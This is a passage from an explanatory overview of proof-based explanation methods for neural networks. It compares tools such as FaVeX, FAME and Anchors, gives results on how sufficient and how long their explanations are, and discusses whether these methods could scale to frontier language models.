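A long input doesn't have to be split into many features. A user who gives a model 200 documents may only want to know which documents the answer depends on, and that takes 200 features however long the documents are. However, a whole document can change in far more ways than a pixel, so each proof has to cover much more. Even if each of a million tokens were a separate feature, a batch search would need only a few thousand calls if 100 tokens had to stay fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues say their method can handle discrete features by treating the choices as continuous ranges. For text, these ranges would also include points between words that no real text produces. The proof would still be sound, but the explanation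 could be longer.

Developers could also train models to be easier to verify. FaVeX reached 230,000 ReLUs only on networks that had undergone certified training, and Ladner and Althoff have proposed retraining parts of a language model for the same purpose. This may be the most promising approach because it tightens the bounds directly.

Sampling-based explainers such as Anchors are much faster than proof-based ones, but in tests by Bassan and colleagues they usually selected insufficient features. The features Anchors selected were sufficient in 25% of cases on MNIST, 17% on traffic signs and 3% on CIFAR-10. For SIS, which also relies on sampling, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. Proofs are therefore needed, and even an unfinished proof-based explanation can be useful. Bassan and colleagues' method can stop at any time and return a provably sufficient set of features, though the set will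 be larger than necessary.

### Why it may stay open

Explainers have reached larger networks mostly by giving up the proof that an explanation is minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary features. Without that proof, an explanation can end up including most of the input.

Explanations keep a larger share of the input on the largest networks. With the same ε on MNIST, FaVeX kept 33% of the pixels on its three-layer network and 58% on its seven-layer network. On CIFAR-10 the share rose from 45% to 72%, although ε also doubled. An explanation that kept 72% of a million-token input would be 720,000 tokens long, which is too long to be useful.

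Not all explanations of large networks are long. In the tests by Bassan and colleagues, explanations kept only 23% to 30% of the pixels when the time limit expired, but those tests allowed much smaller changes to the input. On networks of this size, explainers have so far produced short explanations for tiny changes or long ones for larger changes. Short explanations of a large network at a fixed, meaningful ε would be a convincing sign of progress, but no published result provides them.

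Depth makes the trade-off worse. Boumazouza and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic researchers, acknowledge that the difference between the bounds and the true network "naturally widens with depth". If each layer made the ranges 10% too wide and these errors multiplied, the ranges would be 1.8 times their true width after six layers and about 300 times after 60. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, but a method that works on seven layers can fail on 60 for this reason alone, however fast the hardware is.

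Certified training can make a network easier to verify, but Boumazouza and colleagues write that it reduces the network's sensitivity to small changes without eliminating it. They add that even robustly trained models may have provably safe regions that span only a few pixels on complex tasks such as classifying ImageNet photographs. No developer has shown that a frontier language model can go through such training and remain competitive. Even a modest loss of quality would be a serious obstacle, because models sell on their abilities.

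### What the researchers claim

The published views differ less than the titles and abstracts suggest. Boumazouza and colleagues are the most confident, writing that *FAME* scales to large neural networks and bridges the gap between formal guarantees and practical scalability. Bassan and colleagues are more reserved, calling verification "still currently limited for state-of-the-art models". De Palma and colleagues, who reached the largest network, consider even that one small compared with many real applications.

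All three groups want the field to succeed, and two researchers, Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz, co-wrote both *FAME* and the paper on merging neurons. The groups differ mainly in whether they emphasize the progress explainers have made or the distance that remains.

"Large" also refers to much smaller networks here than in "large language model". The biggest network in *FAME* has roughly 110,000 parameters, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 25 million times as large. None of these groups claims to have explained a frontier model or predicts when anyone will. Their evidence suggests that explainers will handle bigger image classifiers as verifiers improve. Expecting the same for models that generate text requires assuming that someone will find tight bounds for deep transformers.
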